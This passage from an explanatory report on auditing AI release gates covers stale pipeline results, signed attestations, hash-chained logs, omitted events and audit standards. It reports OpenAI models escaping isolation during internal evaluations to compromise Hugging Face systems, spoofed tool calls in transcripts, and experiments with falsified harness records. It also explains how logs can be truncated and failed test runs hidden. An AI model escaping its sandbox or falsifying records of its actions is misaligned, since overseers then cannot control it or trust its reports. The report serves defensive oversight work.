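Reused results were most likely to be stale in evaluation stages, which produce the figures a gate would use. Of the evaluation results that DVC's rule reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. The categories are rough because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assigned them by looking for words such as "test" or "score" in a stage's name and command. When they counted only stages that record metrics or plots, 0.9% of commits involved a stale result.

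A changed input doesn't always change the output, so Mukhopadhyay and Nalla read through the code for a random sample of 40 commits with stale results. They confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of these, the change had plausibly altered the output, and in the other 22 it was harmless, such as a new helper function. Their analysis had flagged the remaining four by mistake. In one of the 14 serious cases, developers had rewritten the instructions for AI agents in a benchmark, so the stored scores came from agents with the old instructions. Applying the share of serious cases (14 of 40, or 35%) to the 3.3% suggests that about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that had probably changed. With only 40 cases, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

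These numbers may not apply to companies, which may keep better or worse lists of inputs. The study is a preprint, many public projects are coursework or hobbies, and a commit is not a release candidate. The analysis misses data stored outside the project and files that a program locates only while running, which makes the count too low. Its false alarms make the count too high. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

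### The Cook County valuations

The assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, uses one of the 714 pipelines to produce initial valuations of homes, and publishes the code. Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC file listed the data and settings for each stage but not the scripts that the stages ran.

On 24 January 2024, a developer changed one line of the evaluation script, replacing the function "pmin" with "pmax". The old line capped the estimated values at 1, while the new line raised any value below 1 to 1, which was presumably the original intention. The script then used these values to calculate statistics on whether the valuations were uniform and whether they treated cheap and expensive homes alike.

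Since the script wasn't on the list, DVC's standard command, which the project's documentation recommended, would have kept the old statistics, and a gate that checked only the listed inputs would have accepted them. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers added the missing scripts to the list, with the evaluation stage stale 50 times. They found none in the next 141 commits. Even a well-maintained pipeline can have this gap for a long time. The staff could have forced a full rerun, so the stale results don't prove that the office relied on a wrong figure.

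### Finding the missing inputs

The Cook County maintainers corrected their list by hand, but a program can do much of this work by following each script's imports and adding the files it finds. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared this remedy with several others.

| What triggers a rerun | Stage executions needed | Commits with stale code or settings | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
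|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a listed input | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| A change to a listed input or imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| As above, or a change to the software environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A change to a listed input, with a full rerun if an unlisted file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Any change at all | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adding imported code is worthwhile because it removes nearly nine-tenths of the measured stale commits for less than two percentage points of extra work. The true remaining rate is unknown, though, because the same analysis of imports was used to decide which code to add and which commits counted as stale. The method was therefore bound to score well, and no row of the table counts staleness from dependencies that the analysis can't detect.

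The last column concerns files that specify a pipeline's software packages and versions. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla couldn't tell which changes to these files affected the results, so the column may include many harmless cases. They still recommend treating the environment as an input.

A developer can also rerun a random sample of the controls whose results the gate reused, and compare the new results with the stored ones. Suppose each reused control has a probability ρ of being in the sample. An undeclared input escapes notice in one release with probability 1 − ρ, and in n releases with probability

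(1 − ρ)^n.

If the developer reruns 10% of reused controls and an undeclared input changes in 20 releases, the chance of missing the change every time is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Detection takes ten such releases on average, so the developer may release many versions on stale evidence before catching the problem.

The formula assumes a rerun always exposes the problem, but many stale inputs don't change the output. If a rerun exposes the problem 35% of the time, which was the share of serious cases in the manual check, the chance of detecting it in each release drops from 10% to 3.5%. The chance of missing it in all 20 releases is then 0.965^20, or about 49%. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% would take 85 releases instead of 29.

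Simulations on the real project histories used a 10% sample and assumed that every rerun of a stale stage exposed the problem. Adding each missing input as it was found removed only 22% of the stale commits, because developers kept creating new files with new omissions. Switching to automatic import lists after the first discovery removed 55%, and using them from the start removed 87%. A mismatch is therefore best treated as a sign that the whole list is unreliable.

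Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to confirm some of the stale results by running the code. They selected 40 cases that seemed possible to run offline, and ran each stage twice before the change and once after it. Only three cases gave a usable comparison, and the output changed in one of them, a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave. Someone had added 13 features to an undeclared settings file, so the stored training table was out of date. In four other cases, the two runs before the change gave different results. Most of the rest failed because of missing files, missing packages or other errors. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the failures suggest that an auditor who wants to repeat a developer's tests may need much more than the code.

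### Signed statements of origin

The six conditions depend on records that identify exactly what was tested and by whom. Software engineers already produce similar records, usually called attestations, to show where a program came from and how it was built.

*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes one such system. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps in making the software and who may perform each one. The person or automated service that performs a step signs a record of the files that went in, the files that came out and whether the step succeeded. The recipient can then check that the authorised parties performed every step, that each step used the exact files produced by the one before, and that the layout hasn't expired. These checks resemble the conditions on signers, inputs and age.

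in-toto's *Statement layer specification* sets out a general format for attestations. The statement has a subject, which identifies files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. A file's name plays no part in matching it to the subject, so giving a new model the old model's name won't transfer the old test result to it. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest using this format for evidence records, with the measurement, the decision rule and the hashes of the contract and context in the predicate. A gate could then also detect an outdated threshold, provided someone programmed it to compare the decision rules.

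SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering. A company can use it to ensure that the code it deploys is the code it tested. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels. Level 1 requires a record of how the developer built the software, level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign that record, and level 3 requires the service to have stronger defences against tampering during the build.

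At level 3, a SLSA build record must list every setting that outsiders can control, but its list of the files that the build used needs only "best effort" completeness. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the record names everything that affected the result.

Sigstore's *Overview* describes a free service that reduces the risk of stolen signing keys by avoiding long-lived keys. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys and proves the signer's identity, for example through an email account or an automated workflow. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The software signs the file once and discards the secret key, and a public, append-only log stores the file's hash, the signature and the certificate. Anyone can later check who signed the file and whether the certificate was valid when it was signed. An intruder who takes over the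 account or workflow could still obtain a valid certificate, although the real owner might notice the unexpected entry in the log.

Developers have begun to apply these methods to AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that signs and verifies models of any format or size. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has since reported that NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, both model-sharing platforms, have integrated its model-signing specification.

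Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA only shift the problem to the training environment, because an attacker who controls it can obtain a valid attestation for a sabotaged model. They cite an early 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a software package for AI applications, in which a compromised component of the build pipeline let attackers publish a version that stole passwords and keys. They also say that both formats assume each product has a single parent, whereas a merged model can have several. This objection seems weaker, since both formats can list any number of input files. According to its own guidance, SLSA offers no solution to a malicious producer of closed-source software. This seriously limits its use to an auditor who can't assume the developer is honest.

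Computing a hash also requires access to the files. If the health chatbot uses another company's model over the internet, its developer can't hash that model, and the supplier may change it without changing its name. The developer then can't check whether the stored test result applies to the current model, which is the most important input. Cesarano and Monperrus propose contracts in which the supplier commits to a fixed, cryptographically identified version. Without such a commitment, the developer could repeat the safety test just before each release, but the supplier could still change the model the next day.

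## What release logs record and what they leave out

A valid evidence record is only one entry in the release log. The auditor also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log and whether anything is missing from it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, proposes a common format for log entries. The table uses this format for the health chatbot on the day its safety lead approves version 15 for a trial with 1,000 users. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

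| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | 2 | Identifies the entry |
| timestamp | 3 March 2026, 16:20 | Gives the time of writing |
| system | Release pipeline | Names the software that wrote the entry |
| actor | Safety lead | Names the person or program that acted |
| event_type | Approval | Gives the kind of event |
| model_id | Version 15 | Links the entry to a model |
| dataset_id | Safety test, version 4 | Links it to a dataset |
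| deployment_id | Public website | Links it to a place of use |
| details | Reason, limit of 1,000 users, link to the test report | Holds everything else |
| prev_hash | 7c1e | Repeats the hash of the entry before |
| curr_hash | b204 | Gives the hash of this entry |
| sig (optional) | Signature with the safety lead's key | Ties the entry to a signer |

Programs write most of the entries. For example, an add-on to the training software adds an entry whenever training starts, the software saves a model or an evaluation finishes. People write the approvals, waivers and attestations. In the design, each of these entries records the person responsible, their reason or statement, the models and deployments it covers, any limits, and links to supporting documents.

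The safety lead might grant a waiver that permits a release without the privacy test until 31 March because a contractor is late. The end date lets an auditor check whether anyone ran the test in time. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, such as "the evaluation covered every category in the test plan". Its log entry is good evidence that the person made the statement but much weaker evidence that the statement is true.

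The "details" field accepts anything, so a developer could leave out the threshold or the number of test questions. To address this, the design includes "profiles", which add required fields and rules for particular sectors. For instance, a profile could require an approval before every deployment, and an auditor could then search for deployments without one.

### Hash chains

The two hash fields link the entries into a chain. The software joins the previous entry's hash to the content of the new entry and hashes the result:

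h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i),

where e_i is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Here are three entries from the chatbot's log.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March: version 15 passes the safety test with 96% | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 3 March: the safety lead approves version 15 for 1,000 users | 7c1e | b204 |
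| 3 | 4 March: version 15 fails a repeat of the test with 93% | b204 | 58fa |

If someone changes "1,000 users" to "all users" in entry 2, an auditor who hashes the entry again will no longer get b204. If they also replace b204 with the new hash, it won't match the old hash still stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose hash is 7c1e, not b204.

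Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a small Python library that keeps such a chain. The check detected every change in 2,000 random trials, split evenly among edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions. Chaining took about 22 microseconds per entry, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. The perfect score follows from how a chain works, as Nakrani acknowledges, so the trials mainly confirm that the library has no serious bugs.

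The end of a chain has no such protection. If someone deletes entry 3, the remaining two still link up, and the log now describes a version that passed its test and received approval. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes software that screens AI-made plans for editing human genomes, explains that the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. An auditor therefore can't tell whether entries have been deleted from the end of a log. (Nakrani's deletions presumably all removed earlier entries.) In some designs, an entry contains its predecessor's hash but not its own. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that the last entry, which contains the final verdict, is then not protected even from editing.

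The developer, who owns the log, can alter earlier entries as well as cut off the end. Computing the hashes requires no secret, so the developer can change entry 2, recompute its hash and every later one, and the new log will verify. Ali and colleagues' software can mix a secret key into the hashes, which stops an intruder who has access to the storage but not the key. This doesn't help an auditor who distrusts the developer, because the developer has the key. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but that is true only if the auditor also has a copy of the latest hash from somewhere else.

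### Outside anchoring and Merkle trees

A developer can make later changes to its log detectable by giving another party a checkpoint, which consists of the latest hash and the number of entries. Suppose the auditor received "58fa, 3 entries" on Friday 6 March. If the developer later removes entry 3, the count will no longer match, and if it rewrites entry 2, the final hash will no longer match. The checkpoint doesn't reveal what the entries contain. It protects only what was in the log when it was made, so if the developer deleted a failed test on Thursday, Friday's checkpoint would match the shortened log. More frequent checkpoints leave the developer less time to make such changes undetected.

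Depositing a checkpoint outside the company is called anchoring. *QCIVET* (2026) lists three places to anchor one: a public append-only log such as Sigstore's, a timestamping authority that signs the hash with the time, or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, argue that a blockchain is worth using when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed beforehand on a third party they both trust. A developer and the auditor it has hired are seldom in that position, so sending the checkpoint to the auditor would probably be enough.

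Checking a hash chain from the beginning requires every entry, which is awkward if the developer wants to show only a few of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore also use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many entries into one. For the three entries above, it works as follows:

1. The software hashes each entry separately, giving L1, L2 and L3.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The first pair gives P = H(L1 ‖ L2). L3 has no partner, so the software pairs it with a copy of itself: Q = H(L3 ‖ L3).
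3. It hashes the two results together to get the root, M = H(P ‖ Q). Changing any entry changes the root.

To show that the approval is in the log, the developer gives the auditor entry 2, L1 and Q. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get L2, combines it with L1 to get P, combines P with Q and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. The other two entries stay private. The proof needs only about 10 hashes for 1,000 entries and 20 for a million. Each batch t of entries has its own tree, and the system links the batches by computing

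R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}),

so a missing batch breaks the sequence. In the authors' tests, the whole system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, and anchoring 100,000 entries on a cheap blockchain cost $2.30.

These short proofs can also mislead, because a developer could prove that the log contains the passed test and the approval without mentioning the failed repeat. An auditor who accepts selected entries should therefore at least see how many entries the log contains and the type of each.

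| What happens to the log | Does the chain alone expose it? | Does the chain expose it with a checkpoint that covers the entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits, reorders or deletes earlier entries without recomputing the chain | Yes | Yes |
| Someone removes the latest entries | No | Yes |
| The owner rewrites entries and recomputes the chain | No | Yes |
| Someone records a false result | No | No |
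| Nobody records the event at all | No | No |

### Events that nobody wrote down

Hashes and checkpoints protect the integrity of a log's entries, but showing that the log contains everything it should requires different evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, likewise warn in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that a valid signature doesn't show that a record includes every relevant fact.

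Zhao turns this warning into a proof about AI agents, and the reasoning also applies to release logs. Suppose a developer claims that version 15 passed every safety test the developer ran on it. In one possible history, the developer ran the test once and the model passed. In another, the model failed the first run and passed the second, and the developer recorded only the second. The two logs could contain the same entries with the same valid signatures, and an outside party could hold the same checkpoint. An auditor who has only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. The claim is false in the second case, so the log can't establish it in either.

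Zhao's model assumes that the developer may omit events but never invents them, and that records kept by others are accurate. Under these assumptions, no sound rule can confirm that there were no violations if the developer could have left one out without changing any of those outside records. The model also implies that one authentic record of a failed test is enough to refute a claim of no violations, while supporting the claim takes evidence that would have revealed any failure.

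Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm's agent keeps a signed, chained log of the emails it sends. The log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server recorded four. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

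### The 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment on working software, reported in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and the tools it uses. The harness usually writes the only record of what the model did. Dai and colleagues found that none of the 16 harnesses they studied kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

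In one experiment, Aider, a coding assistant, was given a hash chain over its own record and then made to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it was bound to, because the harness computed the hashes from the false record.

A program outside the harness kept a second log of every request to the model, every reply, the processes that ran and the files that changed. Dai and colleagues compared the two logs. Anything only in the outside log was an omission, and anything only in the harness's log was a fabrication. The comparison found all 28.

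That test was easy because the researchers already knew what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs with a different model, and later altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and flagged none of the 84 originals. In an earlier trial, it found 109 of 115 altered records but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals under the exemptions written beforehand. Adding exemptions after reading the records reduced the false alarms to one. An auditor who adopted the method might therefore get many false alarms at first.

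The outside log also revealed unintended omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sent several at once, or sent a call with an argument the harness didn't accept, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs, and the harness's records still looked complete.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for the outside log. Dai and colleagues showed language models and people single records without that log. The model that best told altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals as altered. Three human readers, judged by majority vote, did worse, flagging 37% and 10%.

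The experiment used operating records from coding agents, and its assumptions are harder to accept for release logs. Dai and colleagues treat the harness as untrusted and assume that whoever runs the outside log is honest, but in a release audit the developer would often run both. To address this, they tested retrieving the model supplier's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the outside log exactly. If the health chatbot uses another company's model, that company may have similar copies of the calls made during testing, but a laboratory that runs its own models on its own computers has no outside supplier to provide them.

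A second log can also accurately record a false result. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failing test results into passes before they reached the model or the harness, so the log of messages contained the false results too. The log of processes still exposed the change in all 11 runs where there had been a failure to hide, because it contained the test program's own exit code. This suggests that a release gate should record results as close as possible to the test itself and keep the model's raw answers as well as the reported score.

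### Common omissions

Nobody seems to have counted how often release logs leave things out, but some omissions are easy to predict because the event happens outside the pipeline or the developer would rather not record it.

| What the log may omit | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Failed attempts before the passing one | A pass after many failures may be luck |
| Abandoned candidates | The best scorer among many versions has probably had some luck too |
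| Changes to a threshold | If the developer lowers a threshold from 97% to 95% after seeing a score of 96%, the result looks like an ordinary pass |
| Effort spent eliciting capabilities | A low score on a test for a dangerous ability may mean that the testers didn't try hard enough |
| Dissent | An objection may identify a fault that the tests missed |
| Verbal approvals | Nobody can check who approved what, or which evidence they had |
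| Use inside the company before release | The model may do harm before the gate considers it |

The audit-trail design of January 2026 would record failed tests as well as passed ones, provided they run through the pipeline. A trial run on an engineer's laptop would leave no entry. Dissent is less likely to appear, because the design's command-line tool has commands to approve, waive or attest, but none to refuse or object. An employee could describe an objection in another entry's free text, but an auditor searching by event type would miss it.

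People often record verbal approvals later, when they tidy up the log. The timestamp then gives the time of writing, which may be days after the conversation and after the release. A late entry is better than none if it gives both the time of the approval and the time of writing.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, for example with better prompts, extra tools or further training. For a dangerous ability, a low score counts as a pass, so a model is more likely to pass if testers put less effort into elicitation. An auditor who sees only "score: 12%" in a log can't tell whether testers spent an afternoon on simple prompts or experts worked for a month. The log should also include the hours spent, the tools provided and the methods tried.

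Internal use matters most at frontier laboratories, where a model may be able to cause damage before anyone outside has access to it. Kainan and Hershman report that in July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A release log that started with the release decision would omit this incident. An independent review also found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so even a complete set of transcripts would have needed checking.

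### Passing at the twentieth attempt

The effect of hidden failures is easy to calculate. Suppose the health chatbot's safety test has 28 questions, the gate allows no wrong answers, and a poor candidate gets each question wrong one time in ten. It passes a single run with probability 0.9^28, or about 5%. If the developer runs the test n times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

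1 − 0.95^n.

| Runs | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

After 20 runs, the poor candidate is more likely than not to have passed at least once. If the log contains only the successful run, the auditor sees a result that such a candidate would get only 5% of the time in a single run, and may reasonably find it convincing. The same formula applies if the developer tests 20 equally poor versions once each and releases the one that passes, so the log should also include abandoned candidates.

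An auditor who knows about all 20 runs can ask for a stricter test. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5%, the chance in each run has to be about 0.26%, which would require 57 questions answered without a mistake instead of 28. Requiring one fresh run after the first pass would take less testing. The poor candidate would pass that run only 5% of the time, provided the developer can't repeat it.

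Real runs may not be independent. If the questions stay the same and the model answers them almost identically each time, the chance of passing at least once in 20 runs may be only slightly above 5%. This may have happened with the marketing assistant's gate, where the safety score changed only when the question set did.

Repeated failures alone aren't a sign of misconduct, because developers are supposed to fix what a test reveals and try again. Those fixes should raise the candidate's chance of passing. The auditor therefore needs to know what changed between attempts as well as how many there were. If the developer changed nothing, the candidate may well have passed by luck. If the developer adjusted the model until it could answer those 28 questions, a pass may be weak evidence of how it would do on others.

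### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal rule on AI logs would fill few of these gaps. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, supporting monitoring after the system is on the market, and monitoring its operation.

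An operating log concerns how the system behaves and changes over its life. It might help to show that a modified version had gone into use, but it needn't contain the failed tests, the threshold or the names of the people who approved the release.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law passed that summer postponed it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety legislation. Technical standards are also unfinished. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was at the final-draft stage in late August 2026.

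### Reasons to leave things out

Some omissions are reasonable. The health chatbot's test questions might come from real patients, and a full log of staff discussions could be used to monitor employees. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* therefore recommends recording as little personal information as possible and recording who looks at the log.

Security is a good reason to restrict some entries, such as a prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of a model. The log can still record that the prompt exists, what it achieved and who holds it. Ali and colleagues similarly published scores and gene names from their screening data, but no biological sequences.

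Cost is a weaker argument. A release log has far fewer entries than an operating log that covers every conversation, and hashing them takes almost no computation. Raw test answers take more space, but discarding them limits later review. Ali and colleagues kept only summary results and the parsed verdicts from one of their comparisons with language models, so nobody can now go back to the models' original responses. The larger expense is probably the staff time needed to write down reasons and read them.

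Legal exposure is the hardest reason to assess for leaving objections out of a release log. A written objection could become evidence in a lawsuit, and employees who know this may raise their doubts only in conversation. Requiring full minutes of every disagreement could therefore reduce written dissent. But the same concern gives developers a motive to leave out what auditors most need. One compromise is to log that someone objected and what the objection was about, and restrict access to the full text, although developers and auditors may then dispute who should see it.

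### Partial remedies

Selective disclosure lets a developer log sensitive material without showing it to everyone. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the developer derives a key for each batch of entries from a master secret, then derives a key for each entry from its batch key. The developer encrypts the contents and gives the auditor keys only for the entries under examination. The auditor decrypts those entries and checks them against the hashes in the log, but can't read the others. The entries that are still encrypted count towards the total, so the auditor can ask what they are.

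This helps more with privacy and security than with lawsuits, because anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a subpoena, can read the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and say their scheme is for cooperative audits.

Second records address completeness more directly. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every type of important action and routinely comparing the two records. The second record needs only the fields required to check the claim, which reduces the privacy problem. For the chatbot, it might contain the time of each test run, the hash of the model and the score, but none of the questions. It would miss any test that doesn't pass through the second writer's system.

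A developer can also register each test run beforehand by sending another party the candidate's hash, the test version and the threshold. A missing result is then visible, and the developer can't quietly lower the threshold afterwards. Researchers already do something similar. Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments and reported both the 45 that held and those that didn't. Ali and colleagues' fixed analysis plans record which planned upgrades missed their targets.

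Registration works badly if it is optional, because a developer could try the test 20 times in private, find a version that passes reliably on those questions, and register only the final run. To prevent this, the auditor could keep the questions and release a fresh set for each registered run. Doctors would have to write and check many more questions for the health chatbot, so its developer might do this only for the last safety test before release.

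## How an auditor tests a gate and its records

Before the auditor opens any of these records, the auditor and the developer have to agree on what the records should prove. A claim such as "No model ships without passing our safety gate" leaves open which version of the gate's rules applies, whether a trial with 1,000 users counts as shipping, and whether a model released under a waiver has passed. Zhao would have the developer settle these points in writing, as the four elements of an auditable claim. For the health chatbot, the result might look like this.

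| Element | Entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Version 3 of the gate's rules. A version may answer the public only after the gate has returned "release", or has referred it to people and the safety lead has approved it. The decision and any approval must give the candidate's hash. A waiver doesn't count as a pass. |
| Actions and period | Every version that answered members of the public, trials included, from 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
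| Records and writers | Hosting log, with the hash and running times of each live version (written by the outside company that runs the servers); decision log (written by the gate, which the release team runs); approval log (written by the company's sign-in system, which the IT team runs) |
| Decision rule | Compare every version in the hosting log with the decision and approval logs, and apply the three verdicts below |

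The claim is now that every version the public used in those six months had first passed the gate under version 3 of its rules. This is narrower than the slogan, since it leaves out use by the developer's own staff and the quality of the gate's tests.

### From the claim to a verdict

Under Zhao's rule, the claim is supported if the evidence covers every version in scope and each one met the policy. It is contradicted if authentic records show that at least one version in scope broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

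A single version that skipped the gate disproves the claim that every live version went through it. Even perfect records for fifty versions can't support that claim if a fifty-first could have gone live without leaving a trace.

With contradiction, the violation will often be a missing decision record. A record may be missing because the gate never ran or because someone lost the file, so Zhao treats an absence as a violation only if the log that should contain the record is complete for that period.

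Suppose the auditor starts with only the gate's configuration and its decision log, which lists 11 versions, all marked "release". The configuration shows how the developer set up the pipeline but not what happened in April, and the log omits any version that never reached the gate. The auditor can't decide whether the claim is true without the hosting log.

The hosting company then supplies its log, which lists 12 versions. The extra version served the public for six hours on 9 April. The decision log has no gaps in its numbering and matches the weekly checkpoints the auditor received, but it contains no decision for that version's hash, so the claim is contradicted. An engineer may have been rushing out an urgent correction, but that would not change the verdict. If a storage failure had destroyed that week's decisions, the claim would be undecidable again, and the auditor would report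 the lost log as a separate fault in the developer's record-keeping.

Suppose instead that each of the 12 hashes has a matching decision made before that version went live, and that the approval log covers the two versions the gate referred to people. If the public can reach the chatbot only through the hosting company's servers, the claim is supported.

This last verdict depends heavily on who writes the hosting log. Zhao's proofs assume a writer whom the audited party can't influence. Another team in the same firm counts as independent if the audited party is only the team that runs the system. That may be fine for an internal check, but an external auditor examining the whole company should be more careful, because the same managers may direct both teams.

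A recorded approval may similarly fail to show that the required approval was given. In Zhao's invented case of an agent that sends emails, a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window and the agent recorded the click. But the policy required an approval on a separate server, tied to the recipient and the attachment. That server had none, so the email violated the policy. "Looks good, ship it" in a team chat is equally weak evidence for a release, because nobody can tell which candidate the writer meant.

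Zhao made up these records for teaching and hasn't tested the method, so it isn't known how often two auditors using it would reach the same verdict.

### Tests of an automated gate

Matching the logs shows whether the developer used the gate, but not whether it worked properly. Financial auditors face the same question with software that approves payments or matches invoices. *AS 2201*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), covers audits of companies' internal controls over financial reporting. Financial auditors call any procedure that prevents or detects errors a control, so the whole release gate would count as an automated control.

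The standard treats a control's design and its operation separately. A control is effective in design if it would meet its objective when competent people operate it as prescribed, and effective in operation if it runs as designed. The standard also ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they usually give. The weakest is asking staff, which is never enough by itself, followed by watching the process, inspecting documents and, strongest of all, independently performing the control again.

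An auditor starts inspecting a gate by comparing its written policy with the code that ran, including what the code does when a score equals the threshold or is missing. This comparison alone would have exposed the faults in Catapang's refund rule and Maiorano's pseudocode.

The auditor then gives the gate cases with known answers. If the safety threshold is 95%, a valid record with 96% should lead to release, and one with 94% shouldn't. An expired record, or one with another version's hash, should also stop the release. The nine manipulations that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried are good further cases. The auditor can run all of these on a copy of the gate, after checking that its code has the same hash as the live gate's. The cases that should fail matter most, because ordinary use may rarely exercise the code that stops a release. The marketing assistant's gate, for example, never returned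 "hold".

A few such cases can be enough because a program treats identical inputs identically. A person who runs a check by hand may occasionally forget it. If that happened one time in 20, a sample of 45 decisions would still have about a 10% chance of containing no lapse (0.95^45). With a program, an auditor who tests one case for each branch of the rule learns about nearly every decision that the same code made.

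But it gives the auditor no evidence about different code. Suppose someone lowered the threshold to 90% for two hours in April, released a version that had scored 92%, and then restored the old value. Every test case run in July would still give the right answer. The PCAOB accordingly says that an automated control is generally lower risk if the relevant "information technology general controls" are effective. These are the company's controls over its computer systems as a whole, such as limits on who can change a program.

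The auditor lists everyone who can edit the gate's code, thresholds, test questions or list of mandatory checks, and everyone who can put a model live without using the gate. For a sample of past changes, the auditor checks whether someone other than the author approved each one. April's edit should appear in the change history, and recomputing April's decision from the recorded score and the threshold in the policy would also reveal it.

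US auditors can sometimes carry a conclusion about an automated control into later years without repeating the previous year's tests, a practice called benchmarking. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally an appropriate interval before retesting, but warns that high-risk areas such as revenue typically don't qualify. Three years seems far too long for a safety gate whose questions and graders may change every month. Benchmarking might suit the few lines of code that compare a score with a threshold, as long as nobody edits them.

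### Matching releases and decisions in both directions

Zhao explains that the international auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes occurrence (recorded events really happened) from completeness (every event has a record). An auditor can test completeness by looking up each version from the hosting log in the decision log, which can reveal versions that skipped the gate. Checking the releases in the decision log against the hosting log tests occurrence, and can reveal a recorded release that never happened or one whose live files differ from the approved ones. The auditor should also search the hosting log for the hash of every version that the gate held.

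The list of versions has to be complete before the auditor samples from it, because a version missing from the list can't be selected. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to obtain an inventory of every model the company developed or modified in the period. Auditors then check the inventory against training logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines before choosing models to examine.

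With only 12 releases, an auditor has little reason to sample. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, lists automated procedures among the situations in which an auditor might examine every item. If the auditor instead picks out suspicious releases, they can't project the results onto the rest under the standard.

The same standard covers how a record reaches the auditor. If the developer produced the information, as with the decision log, the auditor must test its accuracy and completeness or test the developer's controls over them. If the developer received the hosting log from the hosting company and passed it on as a spreadsheet, the auditor must find out how the developer obtained and stored it, and must either test it for alterations or test the controls that should prevent them. Getting the log directly from the hosting company is simpler, and the PCAOB generally regards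 evidence that the auditor obtains directly as more reliable.

According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, these amended rules on electronic information apply to audits of fiscal years that began on or after 15 December 2025. The international counterpart, ISA 500, is still under revision. The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and the board's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for a final text. Until then, the existing standard applies. None of these standards was written for AI gates, and an auditor who uses their method on a chatbot is not legally required to do so.

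### Where re-running the tests gets harder

An auditor can repeat a gate's work at three depths. Recomputing the decision from the recorded scores should give exactly the same outcome. Grading the stored answers again should give nearly the same scores, or exactly the same if the grader is a fixed check. Asking the model all the questions again gives the strongest evidence, but the answers will probably differ from the originals.

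The auditor therefore needs to decide beforehand how large a difference is tolerable. If a version answers a share p of n questions acceptably, and each answer varies independently, two honest runs should differ by less than

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

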